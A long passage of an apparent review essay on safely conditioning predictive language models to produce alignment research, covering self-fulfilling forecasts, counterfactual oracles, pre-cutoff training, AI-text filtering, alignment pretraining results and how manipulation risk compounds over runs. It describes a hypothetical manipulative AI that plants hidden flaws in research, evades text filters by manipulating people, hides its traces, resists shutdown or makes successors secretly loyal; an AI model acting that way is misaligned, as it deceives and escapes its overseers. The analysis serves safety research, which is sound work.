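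Hubinger and colleagues worry most about a model that steers towards predictable worlds, because dead people are easier to predict than living ones. Readers could refuse to act on a prediction that looks bad, but that would push the model towards futures that only look good. A bad prediction sometimes also comes true even though everyone dislikes it. For example, if a trusted model forecasts a fall in the stock market, each investor does better by selling, and their sales cause the fall.

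### Committing to ignore the answer

The counterfactual oracle of Armstrong and O'Rourke avoids self-fulfilling answers by predicting what would happen if nobody read them. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes a variant in which answers go unread only in the world that the system uses for planning, so people can read all the real ones. Askers could imitate this with a language model by also conditioning it on people ignoring its output.

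However, people seldom build a powerful predictor and then ignore it. Hubinger and colleagues warn that a model might predict that a deceptive AI has already taken over, since that would explain the odd behaviour. They suggest that users commit to ignoring the output whenever a true random number generator, such as a quantum device, produces a certain number, and then condition the model on that number coming up. Nobody in the predicted world then has to behave strangely, and no AI can influence a truly random number.

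Suppose the askers ignore an answer only when a device produces a chosen number, which happens one time in 1,000. That number is equally unlikely in natural and manipulative worlds, so observing it directly doesn't change the odds of manipulation. But the model receives only a report of the number, and an AI could have hacked the device. If a manipulative AI would fake the number in 10 percent of cases, conditioning on the report multiplies the odds of manipulation by about 100.

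The askers can reduce this effect by ignoring answers more often, though this wastes more answers. If they toss a fair quantum coin and ignore half of all answers, the same chance of tampering multiplies the odds by only 1.1. Even if tampering were certain, the factor would be 2. A coin toss would also give people in the predicted world less reason to suspect that they are in a simulation than a very unlikely number would.

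*Strategy For Conditioning Generative Models* considers whether such commitments could do much more. People could promise to give up predictive models and do something else useful if a billion-sided die comes up 1, then have the model predict the world where it does. In that world, people would behave unusually for an ordinary reason. But if an AI could fake the roll, conditioning on a 1 might multiply the odds of manipulation by as much as a billion. A coin toss wouldn't work instead, because few people would accept an even chance of having to keep the promise.

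More recently, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) also proposed asking questions on the assumption that nobody acts on the answer. A non-agentic "Scientist AI" would estimate the probability of an event as if its output were deleted immediately. The paper warns that if this assumption contradicts the training data outright, the probability is undefined and any answer could seem valid. To manage this risk, a second copy of the system could assess whether showing people the first copy's answer would cause harm.

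Heitzig objects that a counterfactual answer describes a world where nobody reads it, which is the wrong world once people have read it. In Heitzig's alternative, the answer can still influence the outcome, but the oracle can't choose between fixed points. Instead, it reports a set of probabilities that a rule selects in advance. The calculation starts with the probability that would result if the oracle gave no answer. It then adds to the set the probabilities that would result from every answer a reader could draw from the set so far, and repeats this until the set stops growing. In simple cases, the result is an interval. If the startup's chance without a forecast were 0.3, the interval would run from 0.3 down to 0.1, the fixed point that repeated forecasts would lead to.

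Heitzig's objection matters less for research than for forecasts. A founder who asks for a forecast wants to know what will happen in her own world, whereas a sound proof from a world that ignored its predictor is still sound in ours. Heitzig's solution also suits forecasts better, because an interval of probabilities is usable, but it isn't clear what someone should do with a set of mutually incompatible papers.

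Another approach is to train a predictor that never chooses its answers for their effects. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) call for "consequence-invariant" training in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. This training depends only on a fixed dataset and the model's prior assumptions, so the effects of a released prediction never act as a reward. They prove that, under certain assumptions, it is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor, because a dangerous one would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions, and nothing in training would favour that pattern.

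The proof covers only goals that arise in the predictor. Even a completely disinterested predictor, asked what a manipulative AI would publish, will honestly predict a manipulative paper. Bengio and colleagues would instead have people ask whether statements about the world are true, and would train the predictor on data that separate facts from records of what someone claimed. They set out requirements for that separation but no finished method.

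### Why aligned AI systems are a problem too

Ignoring a model's answers may not stop them from fulfilling themselves if the predicted world contains other predictors. Another model might predict what the first would have written and also predict that people would read it. The unread answer would then affect the world through the other model's forecasts. Armstrong and O'Rourke noticed a simple case of this, in which people respond to an erased answer by asking a second oracle the same question. The first oracle then has to predict a world in which people act on the second oracle's answer.

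They solve it by forbidding the second question. In a world with many predictors, someone would have to erase all the answers together. If each of twenty predictors had an independent even chance of being ignored, the chance that people ignored all of them would be about 1 in a million. A single coin toss could cover all twenty, but only if everyone who used them agreed to it.

The predictors may also be linked without reading each other's output. Two models with similar training will often give similar answers, so one could use its own prediction as strong evidence of the other's and settle on a text that is self-fulfilling for both. Treutlein suggests ranking the models and training each one only on text from those below it, with human writing at the bottom. This would end the loops if each model's predictions reflected its place in the ranking. But requiring every laboratory in a predicted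 world to follow such a ranking would make the condition less likely.

Hubinger and colleagues conclude that the predicted world probably has to contain no powerful AI. Excluding misaligned systems is enough to avoid a manipulative author, but avoiding self-fulfilling predictions requires excluding aligned ones too, because an aligned AI may make predictions or appear in the predictions of others.

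Hubinger and colleagues' advice on self-fulfilling predictions conflicts with the remedy of asking for aligned authors, which requires powerful AI systems. An aligned AI trying to do good alignment research might well consult a predictor, which would restore the loop the advice is meant to remove. People using the predictor can still specify aligned AI as a backstop, since that condition covers only how people would build an AI if they built one. But they can't make it their main strategy and also follow the advice.

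Excluding all powerful AI is also harder now than in early 2023, when Hubinger and colleagues wrote. At that time, a chip shortage might have kept people from building such systems. Text from late 2026 describes systems that already solve famous open problems, and neither an export ban nor an AI winter would make them disappear. For a model trained on that text, the condition has to include a reason people stopped using these systems. That is probably less likely than a delay in building them, and so closer to the floor.

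## Changing the training text so that AI authors are not predicted

Every detail that askers add to a condition makes it less probable, and so raises the odds that a manipulative AI arranged it. Developers could avoid this problem by changing the training text, which sets the model's prior, P(w). If the new prior gives less probability to worlds with a hidden AI, askers can make bolder requests before they reach the probability floor.

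### Training only on old text

Hubinger and colleagues suggest training a model only on text from the past and using it to predict no later than the present. The floor then depends on how likely a manipulative AI seemed at the cutoff date, which may be much less likely than it seems now. With the earlier prior of 1 in 1,000, a condition that also has a probability of 1 in 1,000 carries a 50 percent risk. If a model trained on nothing after 2015 has a prior of 1 in 100,000, the same condition carries a risk of about 1 percent.

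These figures leave out the chance that an AI arises between the cutoff and the date of the requested research. We have seen no sign of a manipulative AI since 2015, but the model can only forecast those years. If it assigns a 0.1 percent chance per year to such an AI arising, a request for research from 2026 carries a further risk of about 1.1 percent, even if the request includes no improbable condition.

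The remedy also limits what people can ask for. Without an added condition, a good prediction of 2016 to 2026 would look much like the research we already have. To get new research, people would have to specify, for example, that funders put ten times as much money into alignment from 2016, and then read what the larger field had written by 2026. Developers would also lose all the text written since the cutoff. In 2023, Hubinger and colleagues suggested using the text then available to build datasets large and rich enough to train good models far into the future.

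A model might still infer later events from its own existence. If it infers that somebody has trained a powerful language model, every history it considers has to include that event. Asked about a world where chip production stopped in 2016, it might add a recovery or a secret project that lets someone build the model anyway. The predicted world would then contain the kind of AI that the researchers wanted to exclude. This inference does little to help a model predict old text, so training may never produce it, but nobody has shown that a very capable model wouldn't make it.

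### How capable these models are

Researchers have already built models with early cutoffs, mostly to study the past or to test forecasts on a model that can't have seen the outcome. Kelly, Schwab and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models*, trained models on web text in date order and saved a copy at the end of each year from 2013 to 2024. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, used English text from before 1931. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, built TypewriterLM almost entirely from digitised books. The last column of the table gives scores on HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense where guessing would score 25 percent.

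| Model | Text up to | Parameters | Training text | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIT-4B, final copy | 2024 | 4 billion | 1 trillion tokens | 72.2% |
| talkie | 1930 | 13 billion | 260 billion tokens | 49.8% |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.24 billion | 54 billion tokens | 36.1% |

Other models are of similar size. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), which presents models of pre-1918 Polish, also describes Ranke-4B, a family of 4-billion-parameter models trained on 80 billion tokens of text, with cutoffs from 1913 to 1946.

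PIT-4B comes closest to an ordinary modern model. Its 2024 copy averaged 58.1 percent over seven tests of common sense and language understanding, compared with 69.2 percent for Gemma-3-4B, a Google model of the same size. Kelly and colleagues attribute the gap largely to scale. But the 2024 copy's training text runs two years past the release of ChatGPT, and the remedy requires a copy from 2021 or earlier, which was trained on fewer tokens.

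Historical models score lower partly because the tests use modern prose and assume modern knowledge. When Luo and colleagues rewrote HellaSwag questions in 1800s prose, TypewriterLM improved from 36.2 to 40.0 percent and Qwen3-4B, a modern model, fell from 66.2 to 54.0 percent. Levine and colleagues compared talkie with a model of the same design that they trained on modern web text. The model trained on web text did better on average, but removing questions that would have made no sense in 1930 roughly halved the gap.

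Machine scans of old print are also poor training material. Models that Levine and colleagues trained on ordinary scans learned only 30 percent as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions of the same pages. Simple cleaning of the scanned text raised this to 70 percent. They estimate that they could collect over a trillion tokens of historical text, enough to train a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. Such a model would still be far less capable than the systems of late 2026.

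These models also give some idea of how far ahead a model can predict. Levine and colleagues measured the probability that talkie assigned to short descriptions of nearly 5,000 historical events. The descriptions became less probable for events after 1930, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then the effect levelled off. They also suggest testing whether such models can arrive at discoveries made after their cutoff, and quote Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who asked whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could discover general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. Their evidence of this kind is modest so far. Given examples of Python code, models trained on pre-1931 text managed only one-line programs and small changes to the examples.

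### Facts that leak past the cutoff

None of this helps if later facts get into the training text, and keeping them out has proved difficult. Despite a filter for anachronisms, talkie can name Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936, list New Deal laws and give some details of the Second World War and the United Nations. Luo and colleagues mention a model trained on London texts from 1800 to 1875 that sometimes generates the phrase "Digitized by Google".

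Two of the events that leaked into TypewriterLM's training text, the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the Civil Rights Act of 1964, were traced to library records. These records can date every volume of a long-running journal to the year the series began, so later volumes passed the filter.

In Luo and colleagues' test of 1,744 historical events, such leaks were rare. The models correctly described and dated at most 0.1 percent of events after their cutoffs, or up to 0.9 percent under a looser standard. But most of the models also recalled few events from before their cutoffs. TypewriterLM correctly described and dated only 6.2 percent of these, and talkie 34.5 percent. A model that recalls so little may have leaks that the test can't find. The researchers expect the problem to get worse as such models grow.

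Even a small leak of later text could greatly weaken this remedy. A few stray pages about ChatGPT would give a model with a 2015 cutoff good evidence that capable AI arrived soon afterwards, which the cutoff was meant to hide.

Choosing a cutoff date also involves a compromise. Text from before 1931 has almost nothing to suggest a hidden AI, but it also has no alignment research for a model to extend. Text up to 2021 has plenty of alignment research, along with years of discussion of how a misaligned AI might deceive people.

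### Asking a fully informed model about an altered past

Developers could instead train on everything and let askers specify an earlier date, perhaps with date tags. But the training data would then include information that contradicts the condition. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a nuclear war in 2020. If a model is trained on text up to 2022, its data includes two years of news from a world without that war. The model might predict an altered past, as the askers want, but it might also treat the report of the war as fiction or as evidence that a deceptive superintelligence had tampered with the past.

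Models also have trouble ignoring information from their training. *ExAnte* (2025) asked models to reason as of an earlier date. In one test, about 87 percent of answers from GPT-4o and Claude relied on later information when the prompt gave no guidance about dates. Explicit instructions made this much less common for both models on a set of factual questions, but Gemini's rate stayed around 90 percent in most conditions. *TEMPO* (2026) describes a stronger method, which trains a model with reinforcement learning to use only information from before a cutoff date.

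Such training could teach a model to leave later facts out of its answers without lowering the probability it gives to a hidden AI. That probability could still reflect everything the model has learned up to 2026. A model trained only on old text never learned the later information.

### A camera that never records an AI

Another approach keeps recent text but removes everything that AI systems wrote. Articles about AI stay in, so the model learns that AI systems exist but never has to predict text written by one. Hubinger and colleagues hope that the model would then learn a camera that records only the human parts of the world, so that even when predicting a future full of AI systems, it would output only what people had written. They raise three objections. The first is that the filter has to be very good, because if any AI text gets through, a camera that never records AI text no longer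 fits the training data.

The filter would have to remove a lot of text. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) sampled 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a public web archive that many developers train on. They estimate that about 24 percent of pages with enough text to judge contained AI-written or AI-edited text in August 2026. The share has grown by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025, up from 4.6 points a year in the two years before.

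AI-written text appears in every part of the web. The share was 32.8 percent for English-only pages, 29.5 percent for .com addresses, and about 6 percent even for .edu and .gov addresses. It was 11.6 percent among the few hundred domains most central to the web's network of links.

Other counts differ, partly because they measure different things. The Pew Research Center found clear signs of AI authorship on only 10 percent of English-language pages from July 2026, according to ChannelNews' *One In Three New Webpages Shows Signs Of AI Writing*. Unlike Visokay and colleagues, Pew did not correct for text that its detector missed. In Pew's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, the figure rises to 35 percent for pages with a publication date after ChatGPT's release. Pew compares this with *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026), which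 also found 35 percent for newly published websites. The marketing firm Graphite estimates that around half of new English articles are mainly AI-written, and Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026) reports that this share has barely changed since early 2025.

Detectors do well on text that an AI wrote entirely. In tests by Desai and colleagues, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon caught 97 percent of such documents and wrongly flagged one of 9,687 human ones. Detectors do much worse on mixed or disguised text. *Humanized but Still True?* (2026) cites a comparison in which two open detectors caught 91 to 94 percent of unedited model output, but only 15 to 31 percent of human text that a model had rewritten. It also cites evidence that commercial detectors mistake the output of base models for human writing.

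Deliberately disguising AI text works even better. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026) ran AI-rewritten abstracts through a commercial tool that makes text look human-written. Two leading detectors then caught fewer than 4 percent of the abstracts.

Even if a filter removed 97 percent of the AI text from a web where 24 percent of pages have some, about 1 in 100 of the remaining pages would still be AI-written. The model could not then learn the strict rule that Hubinger and colleagues want it to learn, but the filter would still lower the base rate. If AI authors reach some standard ten times as often as human authors, the filter reduces the probability that a page of that standard has an AI author from about 76 percent to 9 percent. If they reach it a thousand times as often, the probability is still about 90 percent after filtering.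 The filter therefore helps least with research that AI authors are much more likely than humans to produce, which is the research people most want to request.

The AI text that gets through the filter is the text that looks most human, so the model may still learn to predict AI authors that hide what they are. A manipulative AI would presumably try to pass as human.

The second objection is that developers cannot reliably control what a model infers about how its training text was collected. If a filter removed all AI-written text, the model might learn that text by any AI is excluded. It could just as well learn that only text in the style of today's AI systems is excluded, since this fits the same data, and it could then still predict text by an AI from 2035 with a different style. This plan requires the model to learn to predict the filter, whereas removing text that contradicts a condition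 works only if the model does not.

Hubinger and colleagues consider the third objection perhaps the most serious. A superintelligence that wanted to get a text past the filter could manipulate people into writing it. The camera would then record a human writing the text, and the model could predict it without breaking any rule it had learned.

People already write up ideas from AI systems in their own words, without being manipulated into it. A filter that used a model to trace such ideas would discard a growing share of new research, and it still wouldn't catch an AI that persuaded people over months of conversation. Removing AI text also doesn't lower the probability the model gives to a hidden AI existing, because human-written text from 2026 contains many reports about powerful systems.

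### Changing what the text says about AI

Because it is so hard to stop a model from predicting AI authors, developers could try to make those authors better behaved. They could add descriptions of aligned AI to the training text, which, unlike adding one to the prompt, does not make the condition the prompt sets less probable.

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested a version of this idea in *Alignment Pretraining*. They suspected that models learn how an AI is supposed to behave from stories and papers about misaligned AI, and then behave that way, which they call self-fulfilling misalignment. They compared four 6.9-billion-parameter language models, each trained on about 550 billion tokens. The first was trained on ordinary text. For the second, they used a list of key terms to remove most of the text about AI, which meant replacing about 9 percent of the main training data. The other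 two were trained on ordinary text plus about 1 percent synthetic documents, which described AI systems behaving badly in high-stakes situations for one model and behaving well for the other.

Each of the test's 4,174 questions described a situation and offered two actions. The misaligned action would help an AI with almost any goal, for example by letting it avoid shutdown or gain resources. The researchers told each model that it was an AI assistant. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote 2,671 of the questions from articles and similar sources on AI safety, and the synthetic documents covered the same kinds of situation. It wrote the other 1,503 from textbooks. The researchers made no documents for those, to test whether any effect of the synthetic documents would carry over to these questions. The table gives the share of misaligned choices before post-training.

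| Training text | Article questions | Textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about aligned AI added | 9% | 6% |

Documents about aligned AI had by far the largest effect, and it carried over to the textbook questions. The evidence that bad examples do harm is weaker, because they raised the rate by only 6 points on the article questions and not at all on the textbook questions. A score of 45 percent is close to the 50 percent that guessing between two options would give, so the model trained on ordinary text may have had no clear tendency to predict either aligned or misaligned AI.

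Removing text about AI helped less than adding examples of well-behaved AI. Tice and colleagues suggest this is because the filtered training text contained almost nothing about how an AI might act when the stakes are high. This also matters for using old text, since a model trained on very little about AI won't necessarily predict a well-behaved one.

### What survived later training

Tice and colleagues then gave all four models the same post-training, with about 2 million example conversations followed by 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers. When the prompt also included a request for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the model trained on ordinary text chose the misaligned action 34 percent of the time, compared with 9 percent for the model trained with documents about aligned AI.

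The model trained with documents about misaligned AI ended up better behaved than the one trained on ordinary text, the opposite of what we would expect if misalignment were self-fulfilling. Tice and colleagues think early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for post-training to correct. But when they added such documents only late in training, some of the models stayed more misaligned after post-training.

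Developers could use the method without retraining a model from scratch. The misalignment rate after post-training was 13.2 percent when documents about aligned AI were added throughout training, and 15.2 percent when they were added only in the last 1 percent. Average performance on seven ability tests fell by 2 to 4 percentage points, although the score on one reasoning test fell by 11 points when the documents were added throughout. The models were small and the researchers trained each one only once, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

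### From choosing an action to writing research

In one test question, an AI designing its successor can either make the successor follow the developers' specification or make it secretly loyal to the AI's own values. This comes close to the worry about simulated authors, because the misaligned author of the flawed training paper faced the same choice. A base model's answer is in effect a prediction of what an AI assistant would do, so the experiment shows that developers can change this prediction with a small amount of text.

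But the models only chose between two written options, one of which was clearly better behaved. Nobody asked them to design a successor, and models of this size couldn't have done it well. A model could learn to pick the honest option in such questions and still include a flaw that serves the AI author's goals when it predicts a long technical paper. To test for this, researchers would have to train far more capable models in the same way and have experts look for hidden flaws in the research those models predict.

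The test also named the character as an AI assistant, but when someone asks for a solution to alignment, the model has to infer the author from how improbable the text is. That inference could outweigh the effect of the added documents. In the experiment, the odds of a misaligned choice fell by a factor of about eight. If the prior odds of a manipulative AI fell by the same factor, which the experiment does not establish, a condition that used to have a 50 percent risk would have a risk of about 11 percent. A condition eight times less probable would bring the risk back to 50 percent.

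The added expectation may be fragile in other ways. Tice and colleagues found that it gave no protection against emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of unsafe examples makes a model misbehave much more broadly. More capable models might also recognise the documents as planted. Desai and colleagues found that the best models can already tell which leading company's system wrote a text. A predictor with that ability could learn that one source writes reassuring stories about AI, without predicting anything similar from an author in 2035.

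## Shorter predictions and smaller requests

A very improbable request can cancel out the benefit of better training text, so askers also have to limit how much they ask for at once, for example by predicting fewer years. Hubinger and colleagues suggest dividing alignment research into parts and running many short predictions side by side, each on a different part. One run might predict five years of work on monitoring AI agents, while another predicts five years of work on reading models' internal states. The askers then combine the results themselves.

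Shorter predictions leave less time for somebody in the predicted world to build a manipulative AI. But if the danger is the same every year, splitting a long prediction into short ones doesn't reduce the total risk. At 1 percent a year, a twenty-year prediction has an 18 percent chance of containing such an AI. Ten independent two-year predictions have the same 18 percent chance that at least one contains it, because they also cover twenty years in total. Splitting helps when later years are more dangerous, because each short prediction covers only the early years. If the model's yearly probability is 0.1 percent for the first two years and 2 percent after that, the risk is about 31 percent for the long prediction and about 2 percent in total for the ten short ones.

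The askers give up depth in return, because ten teams with two years each can't build on their own results for as long as one team with twenty years. The askers may also not know how to divide the problem, though they could condition the model on somebody having published a promising way to divide it.

### Why one answer can't become the next prompt

Repeating short predictions to recover the lost depth can make it likely that a manipulative AI is responsible for the research. Suppose a user asks for five years of research, tells the model that this research exists today, and asks for the next five. Five years of research appearing overnight is far less likely than five years of research appearing in five years. If its natural probability is 1 in 10,000 and the prior for a manipulative AI is 1 in 1,000, the odds rule gives a 91 percent chance that such an AI is responsible. The next round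 would start with ten years of research appearing overnight, which is even less likely.

Hubinger and colleagues note that this can't compound forever, because the model will eventually predict, correctly, that the research comes from a predictive model like itself. They still consider that dangerous, since the model may not predict that such a model would be aligned.

This rules out most schemes in which simulated researchers each solve a small piece of a problem and pass the result on. Imitative amplification, which relies on a person consulting copies of the model, also trains the model on AI-written text, which makes the model more likely to predict AI authors.

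Hubinger and colleagues think amplification might still work if the model learns to predict what the finished procedure will produce, because it would then only reach the result its developers wanted sooner. But if at any stage the model starts to predict a malign superintelligence that is pretending to be part of the procedure, every later stage that predicts the outcome will predict that superintelligence too.

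Step-by-step reasoning is also a kind of chain, because the model continues from text it has just written. Hubinger and colleagues think people will need it to get competitive work out of a predictor, and that it can be safe if the model predicts a human reasoner at every step. But people break problems into steps that suit human abilities, and a model may have different strengths and weaknesses. Askers could specify a human with the model's own strengths, but that supposed human starts to look like an AI. They could also specify a human who is planning work for an AI, but this puts an AI into the predicted world.

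Askers can still learn from one answer before writing the next prompt. Someone might read a predicted retrospective, see that a line of research failed, and ask for a new prediction in which researchers favour a different one. Jermyn thinks this avoids the problems of recursion, because the simulated researchers never consult the model. This approach also keeps the new condition mild, as long as the asker doesn't paste in the predicted papers.

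### Staying close to the training text

Treutlein prefers a slower method over asking for a finished textbook. Developers would train a language model in the usual way, train it further on alignment papers and forum posts, and then have it draft new posts, summarise or criticise existing ones, and expand outlines. They would add the resulting research to the training text and repeat the process, inspecting the model's internal workings as they went.

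The prompts in this method resemble documents the model has already learned to predict. Treutlein thinks this matters partly because small errors in a model's beliefs can have large effects under an unlikely condition. Suppose a model mistakenly gives a 1 in 10,000 chance to a bizarre kind of world. This mistake hardly affects its predictions on ordinary prompts. But if the askers' prompt sets a condition that also has a natural probability of 1 in 10,000, and the bizarre world always meets it, about half of the predictions will come from that world. A familiar prompt also gives the model little sign that it is being used outside training, which makes it harder for the model to behave well in training and differently afterwards.

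The method also partly avoids the overnight problem. If people actually publish each round of research, the next model can learn where that research came from, and no condition has to explain its sudden appearance. But the model then learns that AI systems help write alignment research. Treutlein also warns that a subtle bias could slowly steer the work in less useful directions, and that the method may fail if alignment depends on insights of genius that models can't supply or speed up.

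### How the risk adds up over many runs

If one manipulative output is enough for disaster, the number of runs matters as much as the risk of each. With a probability p of manipulation in each of N independent runs, the chance of at least one manipulative output is:

1 − (1 − p)^N

If each run has a 1 percent chance of being manipulative, 100 runs have a 63 percent chance of including at least one that is. Hubinger and colleagues offer the rule of thumb that people can make about 1/p runs before they should expect a manipulative one, where p is the chance per run.

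Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, apply the same formula to real models, but give each query its own probability of producing a harmful answer. They find that much of the risk often comes from the few worst queries. The same could easily be true of requests for research. If 99 requests carry a risk of 0.1 percent each and one bold request carries 20 percent, the total risk is about 28 percent, and dropping the bold request cuts it to about 9 percent.

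Jones and colleagues can also forecast the worst queries from a small test. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86 percent of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. But they could recognise a harmful answer, for example by looking for the word "bleach" in instructions for making chlorine gas. Nobody has a similar marker for a research paper with a deliberate, well-hidden flaw.

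The 63 percent figure assumes that the model is unsure whether the predicted world contains a manipulative AI, so each run carries a separate risk. If the model is instead certain one way or the other, and only the askers don't know which, then either all 100 runs are manipulative or none are. If the askers give the bad case a 1 percent chance, the total risk stays at 1 percent. *Strategy For Conditioning Generative Models* explains that the runs are correlated only from the askers' point of view. The model draws every prediction separately from its own beliefs, but the askers don't know those beliefs, so they can use each answer to help predict the others.

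Each run in the table, taken alone, has a risk of about 1 percent. In the middle column, the askers think there is a 0.5 percent chance that the model is certain of a manipulative AI, and that otherwise each run carries a separate 0.5 percent risk.

| Number of runs | Independent runs | Partly correlated runs | Fully correlated runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 10% | 5% | 1% |
| 100 | 63% | 40% | 1% |
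| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 99% | 1% |

Even a small independent part comes to dominate when people make enough runs.

Ordinary errors show a similar pattern. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested models on questions that call for rough numerical estimates. The errors of two answers from the same model correlated at between 0.73 and 0.91, depending on the data set, compared with 0.37 to 0.60 for two different models. After the researchers subtracted the average error on each question, repeated answers from one model were almost uncorrelated, which means they varied at random around a shared mistake.

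Using several companies' models might therefore make the runs less correlated and so make at least one manipulative output more likely, but it would also help people find errors by comparing answers. Models may be becoming more alike. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models' mistakes overlap more when the models are accurate and when they come from the same developer. Both papers measured wrong answers, and manipulation might not follow the same pattern.

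A manipulative AI in the predicted world would do better if the runs were independent. Lucassen and Hubinger point out that it could make them more independent by leaving few traces on its world's internet. The model's average probability that such an AI exists would stay the same, but the model could no longer determine whether one does, so the risk in each run would be more independent of the others. The AI can't hide completely, because it has to interfere with events to bring about the askers' condition. They think the key question for any plan with many runs is how much a model could infer from that interference, and they leave it open.

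They also expect that there will always be a point at which people should stop running the model. Each natural answer improves people's prospects even if they never run it again, so they have more to lose on the next run.

### Predicting a plan in one piece or in two

Splitting a plan also changes how improbable each condition is. Lucassen and Hubinger consider a plan with two independent steps that both have to succeed. Let n again be the probability that a predicted world is natural before the askers add a condition, and let x₁ and x₂ be the steps' chances of success in a natural world. As in their comparison of predicting and acting, a natural prediction always delivers what the askers want and a manipulative one is fatal. The chance of success is then:

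Both steps in one prediction: nx₁x₂ / (nx₁x₂ + 1 − n)

Each step in its own prediction: nx₁ / (nx₁ + 1 − n) × nx₂ / (nx₂ + 1 − n)

With n = 0.9, the options compare as follows.

| Strategy | Steps with chances 0.9 and 0.1 | Steps with chances 0.1 and 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Predict both steps together | 45% | 8% |
| Predict each step separately | 42% | 22% |
| Carry out one step and predict the other | 43% at best | 5% |
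| Carry out both steps | 9% | 1% |

When both steps are hard, predicting them together requires a condition with a probability of 1 in 100, which multiplies the odds of manipulation by 100. Predicting them separately multiplies the odds by only 10 for each prediction. But each prediction also carries the 10 percent risk that existed before any condition was applied. When one step is easy, splitting adds that risk a second time, and the condition for the hard step alone is hardly more likely than the condition for both steps.

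Rearranging the two formulas shows that a single prediction is better whenever x₁ + x₂ is greater than 2 − 1/n, which is about 0.89 here. Splitting therefore helps only when the steps are hard, and even then too many splits reduce the benefit. If a plan with a 1 percent chance of success can be divided into any number of equally hard steps, two predictions succeed 22 percent of the time, four succeed 30 percent, and eight succeed 24 percent.

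Predicting both steps together is always at least as good as carrying out one and predicting the other. This result surprised Lucassen and Hubinger because it counts against the natural idea of asking for help with only the hardest part.

The results depend heavily on the assumption that the steps are independent. If two steps each have a 10 percent chance of success but nearly always succeed or fail together, so that both succeed 9 percent of the time, a single prediction covering both works 45 percent of the time. The separate predictions also have to make sense on their own. If the second prompt has to include the first prediction's results, the problem of research appearing overnight returns. Correlation between the runs, however, would make splitting look better than it does in the table.

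The best option for two hard steps still fails 78 percent of the time, and in this model failure means disaster. Few people would choose it unless they expected disaster anyway, perhaps because time was running out. Lucassen and Hubinger give an example in which people need 35 years on average to solve alignment, while AI as generally capable as humans arrives in 25, each with a standard deviation of 5 years. If the two dates are independent, people finish first about 8 percent of the time. A prediction that saved five years would raise that chance to 24 percent, or about 23 percent after allowing for a 5 percent risk of manipulation. For plans like this, Lucassen and Hubinger suggest fitting as much work as possible into each prediction before the chance of a new AI becomes serious.

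### Asking for no more than the model can do

A bolder condition is worth its extra risk only if it makes the model produce better research. Suppose a model can write a competent survey of alignment research but can't solve alignment. A request for a survey might have a natural probability of 1 in 2, and a request for a full solution 1 in 10,000. With a prior of 1 in 1,000, the risks are about 0.2 percent and 91 percent, but the model's ability limits the quality of the work in both cases.

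Hubinger and colleagues therefore advise people to ask for exactly what the model can produce. People could list conditions from most to least likely, measure the quality of the results, and stop when it no longer improves. To find that point, though, they have to go at least one step past it. Having to judge quality is also a problem. A commenter on *The Case for Predictive Models*, Rubi Hudson's 2024 defence of the approach, points out that people who keep adjusting prompts until the output seems better, without understanding why, are close to doing reinforcement learning. They no longer know what kind of world the model is predicting, and knowing that was supposed to be the method's advantage.

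A decision transformer, which predicts a score for its output before producing it, would let users request a particular level of quality directly. Hubinger and colleagues warn that a careless user could as easily request a score far above any in the training data.

Requests have to stop at the max-human level, however capable the model is. Hubinger and colleagues put this level at about five years of work by a very able group. They don't expect the method to work for models of unlimited ability. They hope that the first models able to transform research will still be below this level, and that people can use the predicted research to align the next models.

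One of the more modest proposals is to predict a single researcher who has slept well and is in a good mood. People do much better work on their best days than on their worst, so this could be useful for brainstorming, designing experiments, criticising arguments and writing code. If one day in five is that good, assuming a good day is a very mild condition. It stays mild across a hundred separate predictions of one day each, but a single prediction covering a hundred good days in a row would assume something extremely improbable. The tasks should therefore be small enough for a person to finish in a day.

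### Asking how to ask

People could also start by asking for research on how to condition predictive models safely. Hubinger and colleagues think humans are more likely to make progress on this than to solve alignment as a whole, so the model is less likely to predict an AI author. If useful advice has a natural probability of 1 in 10, the risk is about 1 percent with the usual prior. People still need some reason to trust that first answer, so they can't leave the whole problem to the model.

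The model might also predict that researchers never find a safe method. A careful company that had used its lead over its rivals to build a powerful predictor could learn this too late to try anything else. Hubinger and colleagues conclude that people need to estimate beforehand how likely a solution is, which means working on the problem themselves. That work also makes the request safer, because the more progress people make now, the more likely the model is to predict that human researchers go on to succeed.

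### Whether small requests would be enough

AI systems can already do some alignment research of limited scope. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026) describes AI agents that worked on known kinds of misbehaviour. In one experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 did the post-training of an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 and nearly matched the production version's alignment score on Petri, an automated auditing tool. But the agents need benchmarks to improve against, and no benchmark measures whether a method would control an AI far more capable than any that exists. The agents' success shows that small pieces of research can be useful, but because they also ran experiments, it doesn't show whether a predicted paper is safe to follow.

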